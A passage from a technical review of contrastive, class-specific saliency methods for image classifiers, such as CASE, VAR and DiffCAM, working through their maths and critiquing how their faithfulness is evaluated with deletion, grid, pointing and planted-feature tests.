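$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big)$$

The factor in front affects only the strength of the map, so one backward pass from the probability is enough. This also works for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, which Wang and Wang remove to keep negative areas visible.

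On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the mean contrast looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang attribute this partly to the small weight, 1/199, on each other class. But the 199 weights add up to 1, so a large part common to all the logits would still cancel. The overlap between the top two classes in these examples probably comes from features that a few similar birds share.

The max contrast gave exactly opposite maps for the top two classes, since each is the other's contrast class. It also ignored the third class, so it couldn't show a difference that the weighted contrast showed in one photograph, where the bird's head counted more for "shiny cowbird", the third class, than for "groove billed ani", the first.

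Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the work with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). For randomly chosen photographs in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, the weighted maps for the top two classes were "almost complementary". Wang and Wang had also noticed this, and explain that it happens because those two classes dominate, not because the method requires it. The probability gradients of two dominant classes were nearly opposite in the earlier calculation for the same reason.

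The replication also shows that the appearance of a contrastive map depends heavily on how it is processed. Eriksson and colleagues found much larger negative areas than the original paper shows, presumably because the two teams displayed the maps differently. When Eriksson's team adapted FullGrad, another gradient method, to produce contrastive maps, the maps were negative everywhere. Areas became positive only after the team normalised the maps, so the normalisation set the boundary between evidence for and against the class.

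### A softmax at every pixel

*Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) introduces VAR, a framework that compares the classes' saliency scores at each pixel. VAR first computes an ordinary map for every class in a chosen set. At each pixel, it divides the classes' scores by 0.1 to exaggerate their differences, then applies softmax. It multiplies each class's original score by its softmax share where that share exceeds an equal split by more than 0.01, and sets the result to zero elsewhere.

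With three classes, a share must be above about 0.343 to survive. These made-up scores show the effect:

| Pixel | "Boxer", "tiger cat" and "airliner" before | "Boxer" after | "Tiger cat" after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts mainly for "boxer" | 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Counts slightly more for "boxer" | 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Counts equally for both animals | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
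| Counts equally for all three | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Features shared by closely related classes can stay in the map, as in the third row, which Walter and colleagues claim as an advantage over subtraction. The competition is sharp enough that a gap of 0.1 removes the pixel from the "tiger cat" map in the second row.

The result depends on the set of classes. Walter and colleagues suggest choosing classes that matter for the task, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or just the most and least probable. With only two classes, the shares at each pixel add up to 1, so they can't both exceed 0.51. The third pixel would vanish from both maps. No pixel could appear in both, so the method would again determine the result of an overlap test in advance.

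*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a revised version from February 2026, names the use of logits as a main cause of maps that aren't class-specific and reports improvements for 18 saliency methods on seven architectures. Logits can't be the only cause, because guided backpropagation loses most of the information about the class on its way back to the pixels.

### Contrast with reference images

A researcher can also compare the photograph with a group of reference images, as in *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The method averages each activation map over its positions, which gives a list of numbers $z$ for the photograph and a similar list for each reference image. If $\hat\mu$ is the average of the reference lists and $S_v$ measures how they vary, the weights for the activation maps are $w = S_v^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)$. A feature gets a large weight if the photograph differs from the group in a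 way that the group's members rarely differ from one another. The formula contains no logit, so the reference group takes the place of the contrast class. The group can come from the photograph's own class, for example to show what is unusual about a badly written 0. The map shows how the photograph differs from the group in the network's features, but the classifier's final layer may give those differences little weight.

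In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) generate the reference image with a second network, which they train to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another. They keep the result if the classifier gives the new class a score of at least 0.8, and use it as the reference in methods such as integrated gradients. Pixels that are the same in both images score zero, so the map depends on what the second network changed as well as on the classifier.

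### CASE step by step

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, removes shared evidence from the weights that Grad-CAM would use:

1. Run the network on held-out photographs and count how often it mistakes each class for each other class. This table is the confusion matrix. For the target class $u$, pick the three classes that the network most often confuses with it.
2. Compute $\gamma_u$, the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the activation maps of the final convolutional layer. Do the same for the three contrast classes.
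3. Average the three contrast gradients to get $\bar\gamma$.
4. Remove the part of $\gamma_u$ that points along $\bar\gamma$. This step is an orthogonal projection, and what remains is the residual:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

5. Add up the activation maps with the residual as weights, set negative values to zero and enlarge the result.

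Here $\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

The contrast classes are the same for every photograph of a given class, so they may not include the runner-up class for a particular photograph. They can also depend on few mistakes. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, so if the network gets 45 of them right, only five mistakes determine the three contrast classes. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may fail with little data or very unequal class sizes.

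Suppose there are three activation maps, the gradients for "boxer" and "tiger cat" are again (11, 10, 0) and (10, 11, 0), and each class is the other's only contrast class. The sum of the products is 220 and the squared length of each gradient is 221. The residual for "boxer" is

$$(11, 10, 0) - \frac{220}{221}(10, 11, 0) \approx (1.05, -0.95, 0)$$

The residual for "tiger cat" is about (−0.95, 1.05, 0). Both are close to the simple differences, (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The effect on the saliency map is dramatic:

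| Activations at the position | Grad-CAM, "boxer" and "tiger cat" | CASE, "boxer" and "tiger cat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | 32 and 31 | 1.14 and 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 31 and 32 | 0 and 1.14 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 21 and 21 | 0.10 and 0.10 |

The two CASE maps can overlap only where the first two activations are within about 10% of each other, and their values there are close to zero.

### Why similar gradients give opposite residuals

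The cosine between the two gradients was about 0.995, and the cosine between the residuals is about −0.995. This follows for any two gradients. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients, rescaled to length 1, and let $c$ be their cosine. The residuals are $a-cb$ and $b-ca$. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives

$$\langle a-cb,\; b-ca\rangle = c - c - c + c^3 = -c(1-c^2)$$

Each residual has a squared length of $1-c^2$. Dividing by this gives the cosine between the residuals:

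$$\cos(a-cb,\; b-ca) = \frac{-c(1-c^2)}{1-c^2} = -c$$

The more alike the gradients are, the more opposed the residuals become, and the shorter they are:

| Cosine between gradients | Cosine between residuals | Length of residual, compared with the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 44% |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | 14% |
| 0.9999 | −0.9999 | 1.4% |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 44% |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that if the gradients already point in nearly opposite directions, the projection makes them nearly the same. Applying the projection to the two residuals in the example would give back the original gradients, only shorter. This case may be rare, since commonly confused classes probably share many features, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

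The subtraction itself therefore helps a method pass an overlap test. Suppose we make two copies of the "boxer" gradient, add a little random noise so that their cosine is 0.99, and subtract from each its projection onto the other. The residuals have a cosine of −0.99, so the test could conclude that the copies have clearly different evidence, even though both are for "boxer". We can't tell from CASE's very small p-values on all four networks whether they reflect this effect or real evidence.

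The derivation covers only gradients, but the test compares the final maps, which also depend on the activations. If the residuals were exact opposites, the positive parts of the maps could never overlap. At more moderate angles, how much they overlap depends on the activations.

CASE also averages three contrast classes, which weakens the opposition. If all the classes involved are equally alike, with a cosine of $c$ between any two gradients of equal length, symmetry gives simple results. When $c$ is 0.995, they are:

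| Contrast classes | Cosine between residuals |
| --- | --- |
| Only the other class | −0.995 |
| The other class and two more, the same two for both targets | −0.33 |
| Three classes, the same for both targets, without either target | 0.25 |

CASE removes most of the similarity in every row, but the residuals are nearly opposite only in the first. For $k$ contrast classes arranged as in the second row, the cosine between the residuals is $-c/(1+(k-1)c)$, which approaches $-1/k$ when the gradients are nearly identical.

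Williamson and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 contrast classes, and the agreement between the maps hardly changed. If the opposition were the main cause of the low agreement, we might expect agreement to rise with the number of contrast classes. Perhaps the runner-up is often not the class most confused with the target, or perhaps removing what several similar classes share is enough to move the maps' peaks apart.

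The algebra doesn't use anything the network has learned, so it also applies to an untrained network, where its effect depends on $c$. If each class has its own random final-layer weights, $c$ varies around zero and the projection typically has less effect. But in ResNet-50, the last activation maps pass through an average and then a single linear layer, so the gradient for each class at those maps is just its final-layer weights divided by the number of positions. A researcher could therefore randomise every layer before the final one, keep the same contrast classes, and get exactly the same residuals as in the trained network. Williamson and colleagues report no such control.

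The experiments also compare CASE only with methods that explain one class at a time. They leave out contrastive LRP, which the paper discusses, and Grad-CAM applied to the difference of two logits. The results therefore can't show whether CASE's projection is better than a simple subtraction.

### What the residual check covers

If the target gradient points almost exactly along the average contrast gradient, the projection leaves almost nothing. Williamson and colleagues checked how often this happened. They sampled 500 photographs for each network, kept those that the network classified correctly, and measured the length of the residual relative to the original gradient:

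$$r = \frac{\lVert\gamma_u^\perp\rVert}{\lVert\gamma_u\rVert}$$

The limit for a near-zero residual was set at $10^{-6}$ before the results were examined, and the check was repeated with limits of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$. None of the 4,774 maps had a residual below any of these limits, which is good evidence that the maps aren't products of rounding error.

But the limits are very low. $r$ falls below even $10^{-4}$ only if the cosine between the target gradient and the average contrast gradient exceeds 0.999999995. A residual of 1.4% would pass easily, even though the projection had removed nearly all of the gradient. The paper gives no typical value of $r$.

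After the usual rescaling, a map built from a 1.4% residual has the same maximum brightness as one built from an 87% residual. If retraining the network shifted each class's gradient by 5% of its length in a random direction, most of a 1.4% residual could be due to chance in a single training run.

The check also comes before the final ReLU, so it doesn't rule out blank maps. In ResNet-50, ignoring constant terms, the weighted sum over all positions equals the target's logit minus a multiple of the average contrast logit. Suppose the top class has a logit of 5, the runner-up has 4, and each is the other's only contrast class. If their gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.995, the runner-up's total is 4 − 0.995 × 5, or about −0.98. Its map is negative on average, so the ReLU may remove most or all of it even though the residual is far above the limit. Williamson and colleagues recorded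 the share of nonzero pixels in each map but don't report the figures.

Reporting $r$ and the share of nonzero pixels beside each map would address both problems. The software could also multiply the displayed map by $r$, so a map based on a tiny residual would look faint.

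## Does a class-specific map show what the classifier used?

A saliency map can differ between classes because of how the method computes it, so measuring the difference can't show whether the highlighted pixels influenced the classifier. To find out, researchers have to change the image and run the network again, or train a network so that they already know what evidence it uses.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

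Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels in each method's map for the predicted class and recorded how far that class's probability fell. A larger fall suggests that the pixels mattered more. These are the average falls, with the p-value for the difference from CASE in brackets:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASE | 0.2052 | 0.1163 | 0.1411 | 0.1317 |
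| AblationCAM | 0.1696 (0.006) | 0.1140 (0.66) | 0.1339 (0.22) | 0.1354 (0.51) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1919 (0.35) | 0.1131 (0.54) | 0.1360 (0.37) | 0.1328 (0.84) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.1872 (0.23) | 0.1244 (0.13) | 0.1395 (0.78) | 0.1020 (< 0.0001) |
| LayerCAM | 0.1686 (0.010) | 0.1248 (0.11) | 0.1405 (0.92) | 0.1539 (< 0.0001) |
| ScoreCAM | 0.2059 (0.97) | 0.1248 (0.11) | 0.1349 (0.29) | 0.1473 (0.006) |

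CASE did significantly better than AblationCAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt. None of the differences on DenseNet or ResNet was significant, and on VGG, CASE did worse than LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but in the table CASE did better, with 0.1317 against 0.1020 for Grad-CAM++.

After Holm's correction for the table's 20 comparisons, only the two with p-values below 0.0001 remain significant. In those two, both on VGG, CASE beats Grad-CAM++ and loses to LayerCAM. Its wins on ConvNeXt are no longer significant.

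On VGG, only CASE and Grad-CAM++ passed the class-sensitivity test, and confidence fell least for those two methods. On ConvNeXt, ScoreCAM and CASE passed and had the largest falls, but LayerCAM also passed and had the smallest. Class sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how much the highlighted pixels matter, as measured by the fall in confidence.

The drop in confidence also varies widely between photographs. For CASE on ResNet, the standard deviation is 0.2561, almost twice the average. You would get the same two figures if the network's confidence fell by 0.61 on 23% of the photographs and didn't change on the rest. The table doesn't include results for removing a random 5% of pixels, or 5% from the middle of the picture, so we don't know how much confidence the network would lose if an arbitrary patch of the object were removed.

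### Why shared evidence can matter more

Removing evidence that two classes share can lower the predicted class's probability more than removing evidence that distinguishes them. Suppose a dog's body adds 6 to the logits for both "boxer" and "bull mastiff", and its muzzle adds 2 to the logit for "boxer" only. The logit for "airliner" is 4 whether or not either part of the dog is removed.

| Picture | "Boxer" | "Bull mastiff" | "Airliner" | Probability of "boxer" | Lead over "bull mastiff" |
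| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Muzzle removed | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Body removed | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.12 | 2 |

The dog's muzzle is the only reason the network scores "boxer" above "bull mastiff", so a good contrastive map should highlight it. But removing the dog's body lowers the probability of "boxer" much more than removing the muzzle does, because "airliner" then scores higher than both breeds.

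Williamson and colleagues offer this explanation for CASE's results on VGG. It's plausible, but they could have tested it by recording the lead over the contrast class as well as the probability. If CASE works as intended, removing the pixels it highlights should reduce that lead more than removing those LayerCAM highlights.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes a taxonomy that separates "pointwise" questions, such as why the network predicted "sports car", from contrastive ones, such as why it predicted "sports car" rather than "cab". The fall in probability is a measure for the pointwise question, so it isn't a fair test of a method designed for the contrastive one.

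The same problem affects insertion tests, which start with a blurred photograph and restore the highest-scoring pixels first. Walter and colleagues measured how quickly the network recovered its original prediction. On ResNet50, adding VAR, their method of making the classes compete at each pixel, improved the scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. On ConvNeXt, it cut one of Guided Grad-CAM's scores from 0.81 to 0.53. Walter and colleagues attribute such losses to VAR's narrower focus. For example, VAR highlights a coffee mug's handle, but the test favours methods that restore the whole mug.

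More informative is a removal test that uses the maps for both classes. Walter and colleagues give a few examples with guided backpropagation:

| Pixels removed | Probability before | After, guided backpropagation | After, with VAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Zebra" map | Zebra 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "Bison" map | Zebra 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| "Cougar" map | Cougar 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Lynx" map | Cougar 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

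Without VAR, removing the pixels for either class destroys the prediction, as expected from two nearly identical maps. With VAR, the prediction for each class depends mainly on the pixels in that class's map. The cougar example is especially useful because "cougar" and "lynx" are closely related, so their evidence may well be on the same animal. However, these are selected examples, and VAR sets many pixels to zero, so part of the difference could come from removing a smaller area. A proper experiment would remove the same number of pixels each time and report results for a random sample of photographs.

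### Pictures with holes in them

In a deletion test, a network may lose confidence simply because the altered picture looks unlike anything in its training data. Yang and colleagues call this an input distribution shift and regard it as a general weakness of such tests. The network may also react differently depending on whether the test removes a few solid patches, as with a coarse map, or thousands of scattered dots, as with a pixel-level map.

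Some researchers retrain the network on pictures with parts removed, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. But this tests a different network from the one the maps explain. The outline of a hole can also reveal the class. If the removed area always matches the dog's head exactly, a retrained network could learn to recognise dogs by the head-shaped gap.

Pixels may still be relevant when removing them lowers the classifier's confidence only slightly. As *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) points out, an image can contain several sets of features that are each enough to identify its class. If the head alone or the body alone is enough for "boxer", removing either one may barely change the confidence, even though the network responds to both.

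### Grids of photographs

Researchers can check a map without deleting anything by building a picture in which they know where the evidence for each class should be. Böhle and colleagues proposed doing this with grids in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021). The researcher joins photographs of different classes into a grid, picks one class as the target and checks whether its map highlights the cell containing that class. An example in *Greedy PIG* (2023) combines a lawnmower, a cab, an Egyptian cat and a jacamar (a tropical bird).

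Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, score a map by the share of its positive values that fall in the correct cell. If $a_j$ is the sum of the positive values in cell $j$ and the target class is in cell $i$, the score for an $n$ by $n$ grid is

$$L_i = \frac{a_i}{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{n^2}}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores $1/n^2$ on an $n$ by $n$ grid, or 0.25 on a 2 by 2 grid. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

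The grid test doesn't always work. In one grid, two cells showed different kinds of dog, and the second dog's features influenced the logit for the first dog's class. A map that correctly highlighted both dogs would lose points.

Their solution, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own final classifier. The score for one cell then can't depend on any other cell, so any credit outside the target's cell must be a mistake. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that highlights anything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can have influenced the score. An object detector that outlines objects of the target class would do well in the ordinary grid game but fail this version. Rao and colleagues found that some saliency methods also credited cells that couldn't have affected the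 score.

They also found that much of the difference between methods comes from the layer at which each is applied. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than tracing a score back to the pixels. When they applied all the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

Walter and colleagues used 12,500 grids to evaluate VAR, as well as ordinary photographs from COCO. These are the shares of positive saliency that fell in the correct cell or on the correct object for ResNet50:

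| Method | Grid | Grid, with VAR | COCO | COCO, with VAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The result for guided backpropagation jumps from 0.35 to 0.89, even though its maps hardly change with the class. A small difference between classes is enough to produce this jump. Suppose the class shown in each cell scores 0.5 at every pixel there, and the other three classes score 0.3. The ordinary map for a class puts 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of its total in the correct cell. VAR sets every score of 0.3 to zero because another class scores higher at that pixel, which raises the share to 100%.

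So guided backpropagation keeps a little information about the class, usually in the right place, and VAR makes it visible. But Walter and colleagues gave VAR the list of classes in each grid, and a user may not have such a list for an ordinary photograph. The gains were also much smaller on COCO, between 0.02 and 0.07.

A grid can't test whether saliency maps differ between two classes that share one object, because it puts the evidence for each class in a different cell. If "boxer" and "bull mastiff" both depend on the same dog, their evidence is in the same cell, and the grid score can't distinguish a map of the muzzle from a map of the whole animal. Grad-CAM puts 72% of its positive saliency in the right cell on ResNet50, yet it failed the agreement test for the two most likely classes on the same kind of network.

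### Pointing at objects

The pointing game, the brightest-spot test that Rebuffi and colleagues used, works with ordinary photographs. As in the grid game, a method can score well just by finding objects, so a good score doesn't show that the method is sensitive to the class. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) proposes a control that uses the map for the network's top class for every object in the picture. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, a method that always points at the dog is right half the time in both the ordinary game and the control. A class-sensitive method might be right every time in the ordinary game but only half the time in the control, so the gap between the two results measures class sensitivity.

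Selvaraju and colleagues used a stricter version that covered the network's top five predicted classes, some of which might not be in the picture. A method could reject a class if the highest value in that class's map was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and clearly beat contrastive excitation backpropagation. This version checks the map's location and also its strength, which the usual rescaled display hides.

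Rankings in the pointing game also depend on how ties are handled. Some methods give every pixel in a patch the same score, so their "brightest spot" can contain thousands of pixels. A common rule counts a hit if any of those pixels falls on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score patches. The leading methods' scores also moved closer together when every map had the same coarse resolution.

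A saliency map can be correct even when it points outside the object. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that such maps may be the most informative, because they can reveal that the classifier relies on the background.

### Planted features

Researchers can also establish what a classifier uses by controlling which features predict the label. The experiments in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassign the training labels so that the original pictures no longer predict them, then add a feature such as a watermark to one class. A network that still reaches more than 95% accuracy must be using the watermark, so a good map should put nearly all its saliency there.

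Yang and colleagues' benchmark, BackX, plants a backdoor:

1. Add a trigger pattern to some of the training pictures, label them with a chosen class and retrain the network.
2. Add the trigger to a new picture and compute the map for the chosen class.
3. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the picture without the trigger.
4. Measure how much of the trigger the map found and whether the network's original prediction returns.

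Replacing the trigger with real pixels avoids most of the problem with holes, although Yang and colleagues concede that the repaired pictures may still be slightly unusual. One of their scores adds the squares of two fractions, the fraction of the chosen class's logit that disappears and the fraction of the correct class's logit that returns. A perfect repair scores 2. If the chosen class's logit disappears completely but only 20% of the correct class's returns, the score is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. Measuring both fractions matters because replacing the pixels a map highlights could lower the chosen class's logit even if those pixels don't include the trigger.

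In these tests, the CAM family did better with probabilities than with logits. The same should hold for Grad-CAM with Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, which gives the same map as Grad-CAM with probabilities, apart from its overall strength. Explaining a contrastive score can therefore help one kind of method find a planted feature, but it doesn't necessarily help every kind, since integrated gradients did better with logits.

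A backdoor trigger is usually strong enough to decide the prediction by itself and counts for only one class, whereas natural evidence may be weaker and shared between classes. A better test for closely related classes would use the same kind of dog for two classes and distinguish them only by the colour of the collar. The dog would then be evidence for both classes over all the others, and only the collar would explain why the classifier chose one of the two over the other.

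A map can highlight the right object even when the classifier didn't rely on it. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes an experiment with cats and one other class in which the classifiers relied mainly on the features of one class. A two-class network can do this by detecting one kind of object and predicting the other class when that object is absent. Maps for the class whose features the classifiers mostly ignored still scored well for highlighting the right object, but a deletion test did not confirm that the highlighted pixels affected the prediction.

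### When a map can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear can't be relied on to answer simple questions about a network's behaviour. These include popular methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its average output for the reference pictures:

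$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $x$ is the picture, and $X$ is either a fixed reference picture or one drawn at random from a set. A method is linear if, whenever the network's output is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone.

With only one feature and a reference value of 0, completeness fixes the score at $f(x)-f(0)$. These four functions show how little that reveals about small changes when $x = 1$:

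| Function | Score at $x=1$ | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $2x-4\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.75)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2x-4\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The first two functions have the same positive score, but increasing the feature raises one output and lowers the other. The last two both score zero, although only one ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that risked confusing these last two cases. It took near-zero Shapley values, the kind of score that SHAP computes, to mean that the rules for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results.

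They frame the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises when a pixel gets brighter, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the map and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Each is calculated for the worst case among all networks that fit the hypothesis assumed to be true.

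A user who ignores the map and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For such a user, the two add up to 1 at any rejection rate. The theorem implies that no decision rule that uses only a complete and linear map can guarantee a higher total. This result requires a reference that isn't too close to the picture and a class of models flexible enough to bend as the functions above do, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

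This test differs from the Wilcoxon test of agreement scores, which accounts for the random choice of photographs. Here the network and the picture are fixed, and the uncertainty is about which function the network computes. The user can't learn whether this network's output will rise or fall for this picture by adding more photographs.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods can fail on average over a set of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets. These results address the objection that trained networks may behave better than the worst case.

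The theorem still applies when one class's logit is subtracted from another's. The difference between the "boxer" and "tiger cat" logits is itself a function of the picture, and its integrated gradients are still complete. A positive score for the dog's muzzle therefore doesn't guarantee that making the muzzle brighter would raise the "boxer" logit relative to the "tiger cat" logit. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or CASE, because their scores needn't add up to a difference in output, but they may still be unreliable.

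Several questions can still be answered despite this result. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. If the change is infinitesimally small, the plain gradient gives the answer. For larger changes, the user can run the network repeatedly. Running the second function in the table at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 gives 1.2, 1 and 0.8, which shows that its output is falling. Similarly, a researcher could use a "boxer" map to choose a region to test, such as the muzzle, and then gather evidence by replacing that region with several realistic alternatives and recording how far "boxer" leads "tiger cat" each time.

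### What people learn from the maps

People may also misread a map, even an accurate one. In the viewer test described earlier, people could name the right class for most of the Guided Grad-CAM maps, which shows that they could often recognise the object in the map. They could have done this just as well if the map had come from an object detector. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Guided Grad-CAM helped people place more trust in the more accurate classifier.

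A harder test is whether maps help people predict what the network will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar examples: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples. All participants earned a £0.50 bonus for each correct answer.

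Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one extra correct answer in 14. They noticed more of the features that the maps highlighted, but this seems to have helped them only a little with new pictures.

The network could detect several objects in the same photograph, so it didn't have to choose between "cat" and "horse". The study therefore tested whether maps help people predict if the network will detect an object. Contrastive maps might help more when people have to predict which of two similar classes the network will choose. However, Williamson and colleagues cite HIVE, a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, as evidence that visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong. A clearer difference between two classes' maps could worsen this problem if the difference is an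 artefact of the method.

### A brain scan example

A class-specific map can be hard to interpret when nobody knows the right answer. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025), for example, uses a convolutional network to extract features from brain scans and a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, to separate people with autism from controls. Its map shows the saliency for autism minus the saliency for controls. The signal is strongest in a rim around the outer edge of the brain.

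The paper warns that the rim may partly reflect preprocessing, such as the software that removes the skull from each scan. The pattern appears from the side, the front and above, which the paper takes as evidence that it isn't an artefact of individual slices. But the three views show the same volume, so if the software left a slightly thicker border on scans from one group, the border would appear as a rim in all three.

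The map also describes only the convolutional network, but the support vector machine makes the final decision and may give little weight to the network features that make the rim stand out. Researchers could test both concerns by trimming a few millimetres from the edge of every scan and retraining the classifier. If it were just as accurate, it wouldn't need the rim, the most prominent part of the map, to tell the groups apart.
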